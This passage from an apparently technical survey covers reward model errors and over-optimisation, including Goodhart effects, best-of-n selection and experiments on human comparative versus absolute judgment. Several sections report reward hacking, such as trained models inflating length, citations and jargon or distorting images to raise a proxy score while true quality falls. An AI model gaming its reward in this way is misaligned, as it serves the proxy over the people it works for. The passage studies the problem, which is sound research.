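where u is an error peculiar to each response. The correlation between score and quality is still 0.3, so pairwise accuracy is still 60 percent on random pairs and 78 percent on top-and-bottom pairs. But the longer response now also wins 78 percent of the top-and-bottom pairs. Training on 10,000 of them teaches the policy to write longer answers as firmly as it teaches the policy to write better ones, and adding more pairs strengthens both lessons. Pairwise accuracy can't distinguish this scorer from one whose errors are all peculiar to single responses.

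The size of an error therefore matters less than what it correlates with. A prompt offset of any size does no harm to best-of-n selection. The harm comes from errors that optimisation can exploit. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a system in which an automatic change to the prompt raised the rationale alignment score from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The new outputs mimicked the expected wording, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

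### The inflated score of the chosen response

The response that ranks first among sixteen scores 1.77 standard deviations above its prompt's mean but is only 0.53 better than average, so its score overstates its quality by 1.24. A response ranks first partly because it is good and partly because the error in its score happens to raise it. The overstatement grows with the number of candidates, from 0.39 with two to 1.76 with a hundred.

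Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions. When bidders each estimate an item's worth, the highest bidder has usually overestimated it and pays too much.

Standard deviations make the problem look milder than it can be in raw scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a score X̂ that is the true reward X plus independent normal noise Z, in the same units. The expected true reward, given the score, is then

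E[X | X̂ = x̂] = E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

The last fraction is ρ². With ρ = 0.3, the noise has about ten times the variance of true quality, and only 9 percent of a score's distance above the mean reflects true quality. The top response of sixteen scores 5.9 standard deviations of true quality above the mean, but its true quality is only 0.53 above the mean.

In the normal model, multiplying the standardised score by ρ corrects the overrating. This gives 0.3 × 1.77 = 0.53, which is right on average even for a chosen response, because the choice depended only on the scores. A developer could estimate ρ from pairwise accuracy. But preference pairs do not reveal the average quality of the responses to a prompt, so the corrected score estimates only how much better a response is than that average and is not an absolute grade.

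### Over-optimisation in language models

In practice, choosing from more candidates can make true quality worse, although in the normal model it always improves quality, if only slowly. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. With reward models, the score usually keeps rising while true quality rises, levels off and then falls.

Measuring this with human raters would require an enormous number of labels, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the definition of true quality. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised language models against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning with PPO, and checked the results with the gold model.

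They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from their starting point. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 when n is 16. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

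where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The α term describes the initial improvement and the β term the damage that eventually overtakes it. For best-of-n the peak is at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Larger proxies and more training pairs gave better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Penalizing drift from the starting policy only had the same effect as stopping early, and did not raise the gold score at a given distance from that policy.

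The problem persists without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality and found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted DPO and related methods. Models with less capacity relied more on simple features such as length.

Aouad and colleagues address a question that the 2022 study left open, namely how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their theory, responses have independent normal rewards, and the gain cannot exceed

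σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. Once K passes roughly log(pM), further optimisation has no information left to use and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Five hundred times as many comparisons raise that limit by only about 6.

Score and quality diverge in the same way under newer training methods. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) studied reinforcement learning on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading a response. On medical prompts, the independent gold score peaked at 31.2 percent around training step 240 and then declined, while the training score kept rising to 72 percent. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. On science prompts, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

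*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a worse outcome from training a legal model with GRPO. On 320 held-out questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training and only 4 right that it had previously missed, a net loss of 43 percentage points in accuracy. Its answers also grew by 86 words and contained more citations and legal jargon. Early in the 476-step run, between steps 15 and 45, the training reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on a smaller test set fell from 50 to 33 percent.

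### An image reward near its maximum

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GDRO*, found over-optimisation in the image generator FLUX.1. The task was to draw pictures containing specified words, and the reward, at most 1, came from a text-recognition model that read the words in the image. Slanted lettering that a human would read as correct could score only 0.50. Training with Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for image generators, made the lettering larger and straighter. This raised the score of such an image to 1.0, but the text crowded out much of the scene described in the prompt.

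Wang and colleagues showed 21 people 20 sets of four images: one from the original FLUX.1, two from different stages of Flow-GRPO training, and one from their own method, GDRO, which trains on groups of images generated in advance. The original FLUX.1 had an average reward of 0.58.

| Generator | Average text reward | Share of votes for best overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX.1 | 0.58 | 33% |
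| GDRO | 0.87 | 34% |
| Flow-GRPO, earlier stage | 0.87 | 18% |
| Flow-GRPO, later stage | 0.95 | 8% |

The remaining 7 percent were ties. When judging the accuracy of the text, people rated the three trained generators as tied 83 percent of the time, so the extra reward at the later stage brought little visible improvement. GDRO and the earlier Flow-GRPO stage had the same reward, yet GDRO won almost twice as many votes for quality.

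To follow this decline without repeated surveys, Wang and colleagues devised a corrected score,

r(û − 3) + 0.2,

where r is the text reward and û is the average of three ratings from UnifiedReward, a separate scorer that rates prompt alignment, coherence and style from 1 to 5. The original generator gets 0.45. Flow-GRPO rises to 0.55 at the earlier stage and falls to 0.48 at the later one, even though its text reward keeps increasing. GDRO gets 0.57.

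The formula depends on an arbitrary zero point. Wang and colleagues subtract 3 because û mostly lies between 3 and 4, and they add 0.2 to make the charts easier to draw. Subtracting 2 instead would reverse the order of the two Flow-GRPO stages, with the earlier scoring 1.22 and the later 1.24 before the 0.2 is added. Multiplying by û − 3 makes sense only if a rating of 3 means no value, and the ratings don't establish that. Wang and colleagues also say that UnifiedReward can't measure precisely how severe the problem is. The human votes are better evidence of the decline, although they cover only 20 sets of images.

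### Where the normal model breaks down

Normal noise cannot produce these falls in quality, because if the expected quality of a response with score s is ρs, with ρ above zero, a higher score always means a better response on average. Gao and colleagues make this argument about their own curves and conclude that something else must be involved. They use an existing classification of Goodhart effects. "Regressional" effects come from selecting on noise, as in the normal model. "Extremal" effects arise when optimisation produces responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, longer answers may have been better in that data, but that does not make a ten-page answer better still. Gao and colleagues think extremal effects caused most of the decline they saw. "Causal" effects occur when a feature correlates with quality but does not produce it, so adding the feature does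 not help. "Adversarial" effects occur when the policy actively manipulates the reward model, which Gao and colleagues thought the models they tested could not do.

Rare, large errors are enough to create a peak, even without new kinds of response. Suppose the scorer has ρ = 0.3 as before, except that one response in a thousand has an oddity that gives it an enormous score despite average quality. Best-of-16 rarely includes such a response and gains 0.52 standard deviations of quality. Best-of-100 gains 0.68. Best-of-1,000 includes at least one 63 percent of the time, so its gain falls to 0.36, and the gain approaches zero as the number of candidates grows further. Yet these oddities lower pairwise accuracy by only about 0.02 percentage points.

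Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the rewards, true quality under best-of-n has at most one turning point as n grows. Quality may rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then rise. When it rises and then falls, they call the turning point the hacking threshold, and they propose finding it with a sample of responses that have both true and proxy rewards.

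Pairwise accuracy only roughly indicates which case applies. When Malik and colleagues had reward models choose among sixteen responses, scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with average performance on other tests. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found a weaker relationship in a controlled experiment. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data, randomly reversing a different share of the labels for each, and used each model in turn as the standard of true quality for the others. The rank correlation between accuracy and the quality of the optimised policy was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO.

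Wen and colleagues also tested the normal model directly. Many of their reward models were 70 to 80 percent accurate, which the arcsine formula converts to a ρ of 0.59 to 0.81. Under the normal model, best-of-n should have achieved 59 to 81 percent of the possible gain and never declined. With one model as the standard, it hardly declined. With another, nearly every proxy eventually made the chosen responses worse. Although the label errors were random, the resulting reward models evidently differed in more than harmless noise.

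ρ also changes during training. In the legal model's GRPO run, *Better Call Reward* found that the correlation between training reward and true reward was near zero and often dipped below it. A correlation measured on the original policy's responses therefore may not apply to its later responses.

Ties are a more ordinary complication. Landesberg's main judge used only about 20 distinct scores, so two-thirds of the pairs were tied. Its picks achieved 21 percent of the possible gain, compared with the 27 percent the formula gives for its correlation.

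### Grading a policy by its training reward

A developer can report the mean reward of the responses chosen for training or of new responses from the trained policy. Noise and bias both inflate the mean for the chosen responses. When the trained policy answers new prompts, the inflation from noise mostly disappears, because a random error in one response's score doesn't predict the error in the next. The inflation from bias remains, because the policy can learn to produce the kinds of responses that the reward model overrates.

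With the scorer that gives equal weight to quality and length, if training increases both by one standard deviation, the score rises by 0.6, and half of that comes from length. A policy that learned only to increase length, by two standard deviations, would show the same rise with no gain in quality. The mean reward is the same for both policies, and using more test prompts wouldn't separate them. For the same reason, the mean reward can't be used to distinguish GDRO from the earlier Flow-GRPO stage, since both score 0.87.

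Even a weak second scorer can help if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose its scores also have a correlation of 0.3 with quality. It would then score the first scorer's picks from groups of sixteen an average of 0.3 × 0.53 = 0.16 standard deviations above their prompts' means. That difference is far too small to judge any single response, but across 1,000 prompts the standard error of the mean is about 0.03, so the improvement would be clear. Landesberg makes the general point that averaging over prompts can give a good estimate of a policy's quality even when individual choices are poor.

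It is hard to find a scorer whose errors are unrelated. Gao and colleagues warn that the errors of different reward models may be substantially correlated. Wang and colleagues saw this in a second task, which rewarded images for showing the right objects, colours and positions. As Flow-GRPO raised that reward from 0.62 to 0.89, the pictures lost detail until they were almost flat drawings. UnifiedReward's coherence and style ratings fell, but its alignment rating rose from 3.30 to 3.45 because the prompts described only the objects. Wang and colleagues had to leave the alignment rating out of the corrected score for that task.

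## Experiments on people: judging by comparison and judging one at a time

Some of a reward model's errors come from its labels. A labeller can choose between two responses or grade each one separately, and psychologists have studied both kinds of judgment for about a century. When things differ in only one respect, such as loudness, people can compare two far more precisely than they can grade one alone. The evidence on text and pictures is more mixed.

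### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a way to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of a handwriting sample. His method, set out in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, relies on the fact that someone who compares the same two samples many times will not always choose the same one. Thurstone supposed that the impression a sample makes varies from one look to the next, and that the observer chooses whichever sample makes the stronger impression at that moment. He defined the scale so that the impressions of any one sample follow a normal distribution, and took the centre of that distribution as the sample's value.

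His law states that

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂).

Here S₁ and S₂ are the values of the two samples, σ₁ and σ₂ the standard deviations of their impressions, and r the correlation between the two impressions in a single comparison. The square root is the standard deviation of the difference between the impressions. x₁₂ is the share of choices for the first sample, converted into standard deviations, so a share of 84 percent gives an x₁₂ of about 1.

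The correlation r helps explain why comparisons can be more precise than grades. Thurstone noted that an observer in a generous mood may see more merit than usual in both samples, which makes r positive. Suppose the samples truly differ by 1 and each impression has a standard deviation of 1. If r is 0, the observer picks the better sample 76 percent of the time. If r is 0.75, because mood accounts for most of the variation, the observer picks it 92 percent of the time. The mood raises both impressions, so it cancels out of the comparison, but it would not cancel if the observer graded one sample today and the other next week. Thurstone also described an opposite effect, in which a fine sample makes its neighbour look worse, which makes r negative and exaggerates the difference.

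Thurstone described five cases of the law, each simpler than the last because it assumes more. Case V, the simplest, assumes that the impressions are uncorrelated and that all samples have the same standard deviation. With that standard deviation as the unit, the law becomes

S₁ − S₂ = √2 · x₁₂, or equivalently P = Φ((S₁ − S₂)/√2),

where P is the probability of choosing the first sample and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The Bradley–Terry model has the same form, with the logistic function in place of Φ. If 73 percent of choices favour one sample, Case V puts the gap at 0.87 and Bradley–Terry puts it at 1. Both leave the zero point free. Thurstone simply chose one sample as the origin, because he considered the origin of such a scale arbitrary.

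He warned against assuming equal standard deviations without testing for them. Such tests need enough comparisons. Under Case V, three samples compared in every pairing give three equations for two unknown gaps, which leaves one equation as a check. The general law, with a constant r, needs at least five samples. A preference dataset with two responses per prompt and a few votes on each pair cannot be checked this way within a prompt.

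Thurstone's law describes one observer who judges many times. To apply it to a group whose members each judge once, Thurstone assumed that the whole group's impressions are also normally distributed. He thought this was safe unless prejudices for or against particular features of the samples split the group. Labellers could easily be split this way, for instance if half like bulleted lists and half dislike them.

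### Why people can name only about six tones

In an absolute identification experiment, participants learn a number for each of several tones, then hear one tone at a time and try to name its number. People are surprisingly bad at this task, given how well they can tell the same tones apart in pairs (Stewart, Brown and Chater, *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, 2005). George Miller drew attention to the results of such experiments in 1956.

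Irwin Pollack's listeners never confused two or three tones of different pitch, and they rarely confused four. With five or more they often made mistakes. Psychologists express this limit in bits. Identifying two equally likely tones perfectly conveys 1 bit, four tones 2 bits and eight tones 3 bits. Miller estimated that Pollack's listeners levelled off at about 2.5 bits, however many tones Pollack used. That is equivalent to identifying about six tones perfectly. Stewart and colleagues put the limit in Pollack's data slightly lower, at 2.3 bits. They also collected limits for other qualities, some of which appear below with the equivalent number of categories.

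| Quality | Limit in bits | Equivalent categories |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of a smell | 1.5 | 3 |
| Saltiness | 1.7 | 3 |
| Loudness | 1.9–2.2 | 4–5 |
| Pitch | 1.6–2.3 | 3–5 |
| Length of a line | 2.4–3.0 | 5–8 |
| Hue | 3.1–3.5 | 9–11 |

One might suspect that the tones were simply too similar, but moving them further apart helps only up to a point. Louis Braida and Nathaniel Durlach tested this with ten tones of different loudness, spaced at intervals from 0.25 to 6 decibels. Laming (2023), in *Autocorrelation in category judgement*, gives a formula for the variance of the listeners' errors,

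variance = 1.52 + 0.49 × (spacing in decibels)².

The listeners' errors grow with the range of the tones, and their performance levels off at about 2 bits. When neighbouring tones are 1 decibel apart, the standard deviation of the errors is 1.4 decibels, or 1.4 steps. When they are 6 decibels apart, it is 4.4 decibels, or 0.7 of a step. If the fixed part of the variance were the only source of error, the standard deviation would stay at 1.2 decibels, and listeners would almost never confuse neighbouring tones 6 decibels apart.

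Other experiments changed the number of tones or other items but kept the spacing the same. Stewart and colleagues describe one in which people could tell two neighbouring items apart almost perfectly when those were the only two in the set, but did much worse on the same two items when the set was larger. Since the participants could perceive the difference, their difficulty was in placing an item among the others.

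This limit affects how finely a labeller can grade one quality. A five-category scale from 0 to 4 can convey at most 2.3 bits, which is close to what people manage for many simple qualities. A choice between two responses can convey at most 1 bit, so a single grade could in principle provide more information than a single comparison. The advantage of comparisons, if they have one, is that the information is more reliable.

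### How other items affect a grade

People's answers also depend on what they have just judged. In identification experiments, answers are biased towards the previous item, so listeners tend to overestimate a tone that follows a louder one. Items further back have a weaker effect in the opposite direction. Stewart and colleagues knew of no absolute identification experiment without strong effects of this kind.

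Laming had four people judge ten loudness levels, 3,000 times in each of three tasks. In one task they gave each tone a number in proportion to its loudness. In the other two they identified the tones, first without feedback and then with it. When the same tone came twice in a row without feedback, the two answers had a correlation of 0.52 to 0.74, depending on the person. Someone who had overrated the tone the first time tended to overrate it again. After a large change in loudness, the correlation was much lower and sometimes negative.

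Such effects also occur with more complex material. *Time, space and feature similarity determine attractive and repulsive serial biases* (2026) studied how trustworthy people find a face after seeing another one. In one experiment, seeing a face for one second biased judgments of the same person's face towards the earlier impression, by 0.18 when the faces appeared close together and by 0.05 when they appeared far apart. The bias was near zero when the second face belonged to someone else. A picture's grade may therefore depend on the previous picture, though sometimes only when the two are similar.

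How people judge an item also depends on the other items in the set, an effect that Allen Parducci studied in the 1960s. *Temporal bisection is influenced by ensemble statistics of the stimulus set* reports an experiment in which fifteen people classified durations as short or long. The dividing line between "short" and "long" averaged 842 milliseconds when the durations were bunched towards the short end of the range, and 934 milliseconds when they were bunched towards the long end. A duration of 890 milliseconds would usually count as long in the first set and short in the second.

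The direction of such effects can depend on feedback. Petrov and Anderson, in *The Dynamics of Scaling* (2005), showed people pairs of dots and asked them to judge the distance between the dots on a scale from 1 to 9. Some blocks of trials contained mostly short distances and others mostly long ones. Without feedback, people gave the same distance a lower rating when most of the others were long. When the experimenters showed the correct number after each answer, the effect reversed.

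Labellers who grade responses rarely find out the correct answer, because usually there isn't one. If the results for dots also apply to grading responses, a labeller working through a batch of excellent responses will grade a merely good one too low. A labeller who sees two responses side by side judges both in the same context, so most of that effect should cancel.

### Relative judgment or anchors in memory

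Psychologists disagree about what causes these effects. According to Stewart and colleagues, people have no lasting memory of how loud "tone 6" is and instead compare each tone with the one before. If the previous tone was number 4 and the new one seems two steps louder, they answer 6. Their estimate of the difference also contains traces of earlier differences, which produces the sequence effects. The theory also accounts for the limit in bits and for people's better performance at the two ends of the range.

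One experiment that fits this theory varied the order of the tones. Listeners distinguished neighbouring loudness levels best when each tone was at most one step from the previous one. They did worse when the order was random, and worst when each tone was at least four steps from the previous one.

Petrov and Anderson give memory a larger role. In their model, each number on the scale has an anchor, a remembered magnitude. A new item brings a nearby anchor to mind, and the person may then correct the first guess, for example when a line looks like a 7 but seems a little too short. After each answer, the chosen anchor moves slightly towards the item. In a block of mostly long distances, the anchors drift upwards, so a given distance matches a lower number than before. Feedback keeps the anchors in place. Numbers that have often been correct then come to mind more easily, which pushes answers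 the other way and explains the reversal that Petrov and Anderson observed.

*An Integrated Model of Choices and Response Times in Absolute Identification* (Brown, Marley and colleagues, 2008) combines short-term and long-term memory in a model called SAMBA. Unlike the theory of Stewart and colleagues, SAMBA also predicts how long people take to answer.

Several experiments help to separate the theories. When items are unevenly spaced, a person who knows only the previous item and the size of one step cannot work out the right number. Stewart and Matthews accept in *Relative Judgment and Knowledge of the Category Structure* (2009) that people need long-term knowledge of how the categories are laid out in this case, but argue that this knowledge is not a stored link between each magnitude and its number. Critics of the relative theory found that accuracy improves after very large jumps between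 items, and said the theory could not predict this. Stewart replied in *Absolute Identification Is Relative* (2007), showing that the theory does predict the improvement when its parameters are better estimated, though it underestimates the size.

Guest, Adelman and Kent tested the proposed comparison directly in *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*. Sixteen people saw lines of eight different lengths, one at a time, and reported how many steps each line was from the previous one. They found this very hard. Even when the same line appeared twice in a row, they correctly reported no change only 35 percent of the time (guessing would give 12.5 percent). In an ordinary identification task with similar lines, people identified repeated lines correctly about 65 percent of the time. It is hard to see how people could identify lines using a comparison they make so badly. But Guest and colleagues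 acknowledge that the comparison in the theory might be unconscious, and that their participants received a different kind of feedback.

Laming replies that the experiment counts only against theories in which people judge the exact size of a difference. He proposes that people judge whether an item is greater than, less than or about the same as the one before, and that their next answer is roughly

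Rₙ = Rₙ₋₁ + Bₙ(Sₙ − Sₙ₋₁) + error,

where R is the answer, S is the item's position in the set, and Bₙ varies at random from trial to trial. After a small change, most of the previous answer's error carries over to the next. After a large change, the random variation in Bₙ has a greater effect and hides the connection. This matches the correlations in his experiment, which he argues are incompatible with an absolute judgment of differences. But Laming does not hold that absolute judgment is impossible in every case. He accepts that musicians with perfect pitch have it.

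Guest and colleagues concluded that there was slightly more evidence for some form of absolute memory, but that the question remained contentious. That still seems fair. Laming's correlations are strong evidence that people use the previous item when they have no feedback, but they don't show that people use nothing else. SAMBA uses both the previous item and long-term anchors. To explain how well people identify repeated items, its developers had it use the previous item in place of an anchor on 62.5 percent of trials, which Guest and colleagues consider too high.

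The theories differ mainly in how much they predict training will help labellers. If people can hold anchors in memory, example responses for each grade should make the grades steadier. In Laming's experiment, feedback greatly reduced the correlation between successive answers and also reduced people's tendency to avoid the ends of the scale. For each extra step in the true number, their answers rose by 0.62 to 0.92 without feedback and by 0.71 to 0.98 with it. Everyone did the version with feedback last, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

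Thurstone treated the variation in judgments as a property of the item and used it as his scale's unit of measurement, whereas Laming attributes it to the observer's shifting point of reference. Both descriptions can give the same probabilities for every answer, so we can't tell from those probabilities alone which is right. If Laming is right, the variation can't be used to construct an interval scale of sensation, and the judgments can establish only the order of the items.

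### Ratings and comparisons of text and images

The organisers of the main annual machine translation competition have used both methods. For years, they asked judges to rank several systems' translations of the same sentence. In 2017 they switched to asking judges to rate each translation separately from 0 to 100. To correct for harsh and lenient judges, they subtracted the judge's mean from each score and divided by that judge's standard deviation. This removes one source of error in absolute grades, but it assumes that the judges saw material of similar quality.

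Later evaluations asked professional translators to mark each error and classify its type and severity. In 2021 Markus Freitag and colleagues found that this method ranked systems substantially differently from crowd workers' ratings and clearly placed human translations above machine output. The professionals also had more skill and saw more context, so the format alone does not explain the improvement. Still, a list of errors gives graders something to base a grade on besides the previous item.

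In 2017, Svetlana Kiritchenko and Saif Mohammad compared rating scales with best–worst scaling as ways for people to judge how positive words and phrases are. In best–worst scaling, a person sees several items, usually four, and picks the best and the worst. With four items, those two picks settle five of the six pairwise comparisons. For the same number of annotations, best–worst scaling gave more reliable scores than a rating scale. It also put all the items on one scale, because each group of four was drawn from the whole list. Preference data for reward models don't compare responses to different prompts, so the same method would need groups that mix responses to different prompts.

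In 2012, Rafał Mantiuk and colleagues compared four methods of measuring image quality, including ratings of single images and forced choices between two. Forced choice gave the least variable results and, with a moderate number of conditions, took the least time. The images were versions of the same scenes, so the result supports comparing outputs for the same prompt more directly than comparing outputs for different prompts.

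### Ratings and preferences for the same responses

To compare the two methods for training reward models, researchers need both ratings and comparisons of the same responses. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) provides such a dataset. For each prompt, annotators first rated two responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. They then said which response was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could not declare a tie but could say that neither response was valid.

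The ratings and preferences mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. But when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 percent of cases. Comparison therefore picked up differences too small for a five-point scale to capture. Wang and colleagues had expected this, because two responses can both deserve a 3 while one is a little better.

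It is harder to tell which labels were more reliable. Wang and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The raw preferences scored 0.49. The score rose to 0.84 when the researchers kept the three most similar judgments for each pair and removed pairs on which even those differed widely, and to 0.88 when they also removed the 22 percent of pairs with an average preference near zero. The helpfulness ratings scored 0.79. Removing disagreements raises agreement almost by definition, so the 0.88 is weak evidence that people are more consistent when they compare.

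Annotators rated each response with both in front of them, knowing that they would have to compare the two. This probably made the ratings and comparisons more alike than they would have been if different people had rated each response alone.

Wang and colleagues then trained reward models on each kind of label, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter language model, and tested them on RewardBench, which measures pairwise accuracy.

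| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Ratings of all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Preferences, ordinary Bradley–Terry loss | 91.5 |
| Preferences, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted preferences | 93.7 |

The weighted version multiplies the loss for each pair by 1, 2 or 3, so a pair marked "much better" counts as much as three pairs marked "slightly better". It scored within 0.3 points of the model trained on helpfulness ratings, a difference that means little because, with 2,985 test examples, each score has a standard error of at least half a point. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters less than whether the loss uses all the information in the labels. Combining the two formats gave the best result in the table, which suggests that each provides information the other lacks.

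Training on ratings worked at least as well as training on preferences on a test of ranking, even though preferences train a model to rank more directly. This is evidence against the view that ratings are too unreliable to train a good ranker. However, Wang and colleagues had less success when they converted ratings into preferences by subtracting one response's rating from the other's, then trained a Bradley–Terry model on those preferences. They suspect that people form different expectations when they rate responses individually.

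Models trained on ratings usually gave scores between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful and 3 mostly helpful, while the best model trained on preferences gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend the model trained on ratings for filtering data by a threshold, and say that preference scores are meaningful only when compared with scores for other responses to the same prompt. The 0-to-4 scale makes a score easier to read, but it does not guarantee that a 3 means the same for a poem as for a proof.

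### Where comparisons mislead

How people judge options can change which one they favour. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that many people chose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they had rejected. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) use such reversals to argue that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever seems relevant at the time.

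Christopher Hsee showed in 1996 that seeing two options together can have the same effect. He asked people how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and was like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered an average of $19 for the first and $27 for the second. People who saw only one offered $24 for the first and $20 for the second. A torn cover is easy to judge alone, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, so the number of entries had little effect until people could compare the two.

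Seeing both dictionaries arguably led to better decisions, because entries matter more than covers. But a comparison can draw attention to a difference that would never matter to someone who saw only one option. Chatbot users normally receive one answer, so labellers who prefer the longer of two answers because the other looks thin beside it may be rewarding a quality that users would not notice. Neither method suits every purpose, and a developer has to decide which one better matches how people will use the response.

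Comparisons also lose information about absolute quality. A choice between two bad responses looks the same in the data as a choice between two good ones. HelpSteer2-Preference partly dealt with this by letting people make the absolute judgment that neither response was valid, but Wang and colleagues excluded those answers from the data, so the reward models did not learn from them. Strength ratings and labels of how much people would pay for the better response recover some of the lost information about the size of a difference, but they don't show how good the pair is overall.

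Choices can also be inconsistent in a way that ratings can't. Suppose three answers have these scores for three qualities.

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A labeller who prefers the answer that is better on two of the three qualities will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences, because they form a cycle. If the same labeller rated each answer by adding up its qualities, all three would get 6. Ratings always produce an order, possibly with ties, but that order may not reflect what the labeller cares about.

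Some problems affect both methods. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third, so annotators can each be consistent and still disagree. Annotators may also have no real opinion and answer only because the task requires it. In tests on two datasets of human feedback, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. This suggests that the inconsistent annotators erred in a particular direction, so more labels from the same people would not have removed the error, though it does not show that the remaining annotators were right. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

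### From tones to essays, and from people to reward models

The limit of about six categories does not apply directly to essays and pictures, because they differ in many ways and the tones in these experiments differed in only one. When listeners rated tones that varied in six ways at once, including pitch, loudness and duration, they conveyed 7.2 bits, or about 150 categories. But they rated each quality separately, whereas a labeller who gives one overall grade has to combine the qualities, and different labellers may weigh them differently. Rating several qualities separately, as in HelpSteer2, records more of what people can tell about a response.

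The influence of other items is more likely to carry over, since it appears with sounds, distances, durations and faces. Laming plausibly extends his theory to medical screening and exam marking, but his experiment tested only loudness. An examiner has a mark scheme, can reread the script and takes minutes over each decision, so the effect could be much weaker.

Even if people grade badly, a reward model trained on their grades can still grade well. Independent errors in ratings average out during training, just as they do in preference pairs. The model also normally scores each response separately, so earlier responses do not influence its score.

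A network does not necessarily share people's advantage in comparing. Wang and colleagues also trained models that read both responses and then named the better one. The best of these scored 90.0 on RewardBench, below all the models they trained to score responses separately. The researchers think that judging two responses at once is harder for the network because it has to assess each response and then compare the results.

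The model learns only those errors that depend on something it can detect. Suppose labellers grade a batch of mostly excellent cooking answers, then a batch of mostly poor legal answers, and the context lowers each cooking grade by half a point and raises each legal grade by half a point. The model can detect the topic from the prompt, so it learns to score cooking answers too low and legal answers too high, and more data collected in the same way will only reinforce the error. If the labellers had received the same answers in random order, the context would have varied independently of the topic, and most of its effect would have averaged out.

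## Tests on text: scores within a prompt and across prompts

Training on preference pairs does not determine each prompt's offset, but the offsets could still reflect quality, because the same network scores the responses to every prompt. The standard benchmarks can't test this because they compare responses only within a prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski designed a test called Poolwise, based on filtering a pool of responses to many prompts, where the offsets affect which responses are kept.

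### Measuring what a filter keeps

Poolwise filters a pool by score, usually keeping the top 30 percent, and averages the human ratings of the responses it kept. It reports pairwise accuracy separately. The main pool, described earlier, has four responses to each of 378 HelpSteer prompts. One annotator rated each response for helpfulness from 0 to 4, independently of the others. Keeping 454 responses at random would give a mean rating of 2.83, and keeping the 454 with the highest human ratings would give 3.73. Six open reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 3.20 to 3.33, about half of that improvement. A single annotator's ratings contain errors, and sorting by them favours responses that the annotator overrated, so 3.73 is not a true ceiling.

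A filter can fall short by misranking the responses to a prompt or by taking too many from the wrong prompts. To separate these faults, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept the ranking within each prompt and calculated the best number of top responses to take from each. This would have raised the mean rating by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the rankings as well would have added only 0.04 to 0.06. The comparison somewhat understates the ranking errors, because the best allocation can avoid prompts whose responses the model ranks badly. Even so, most of the shortfall came from the choice of prompts, which pairwise accuracy does not measure.

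### Training with and without a target for the mean

If the offsets matter this much, training a model to get them right should improve its selections. Suppose a model learns from human ratings by minimising squared error. For a prompt with n responses, let eⱼ be the score of response j minus its rating, and let ē be the average of these errors. The loss for the prompt splits into two parts:

(1/n) Σ eⱼ² = (1/n) Σ (eⱼ − ē)² + ē².

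Adding a constant to all the prompt's scores changes ē², the squared gap between the prompt's mean score and its mean rating, but not the sum on the right. In the earlier example of a perfect ranker that selected the wrong responses, ē² made up nearly all of the squared error of 5.8.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained three versions of a reward model that differed only in this last term. One used the correct mean rating for each prompt, another used mean ratings shuffled among the prompts, and the third dropped the term. They trained each version five times at two sizes on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts and tested it on 1,123 others.

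| Parameters | Target for the prompt's mean | Pairwise accuracy | Mean rating of kept responses |
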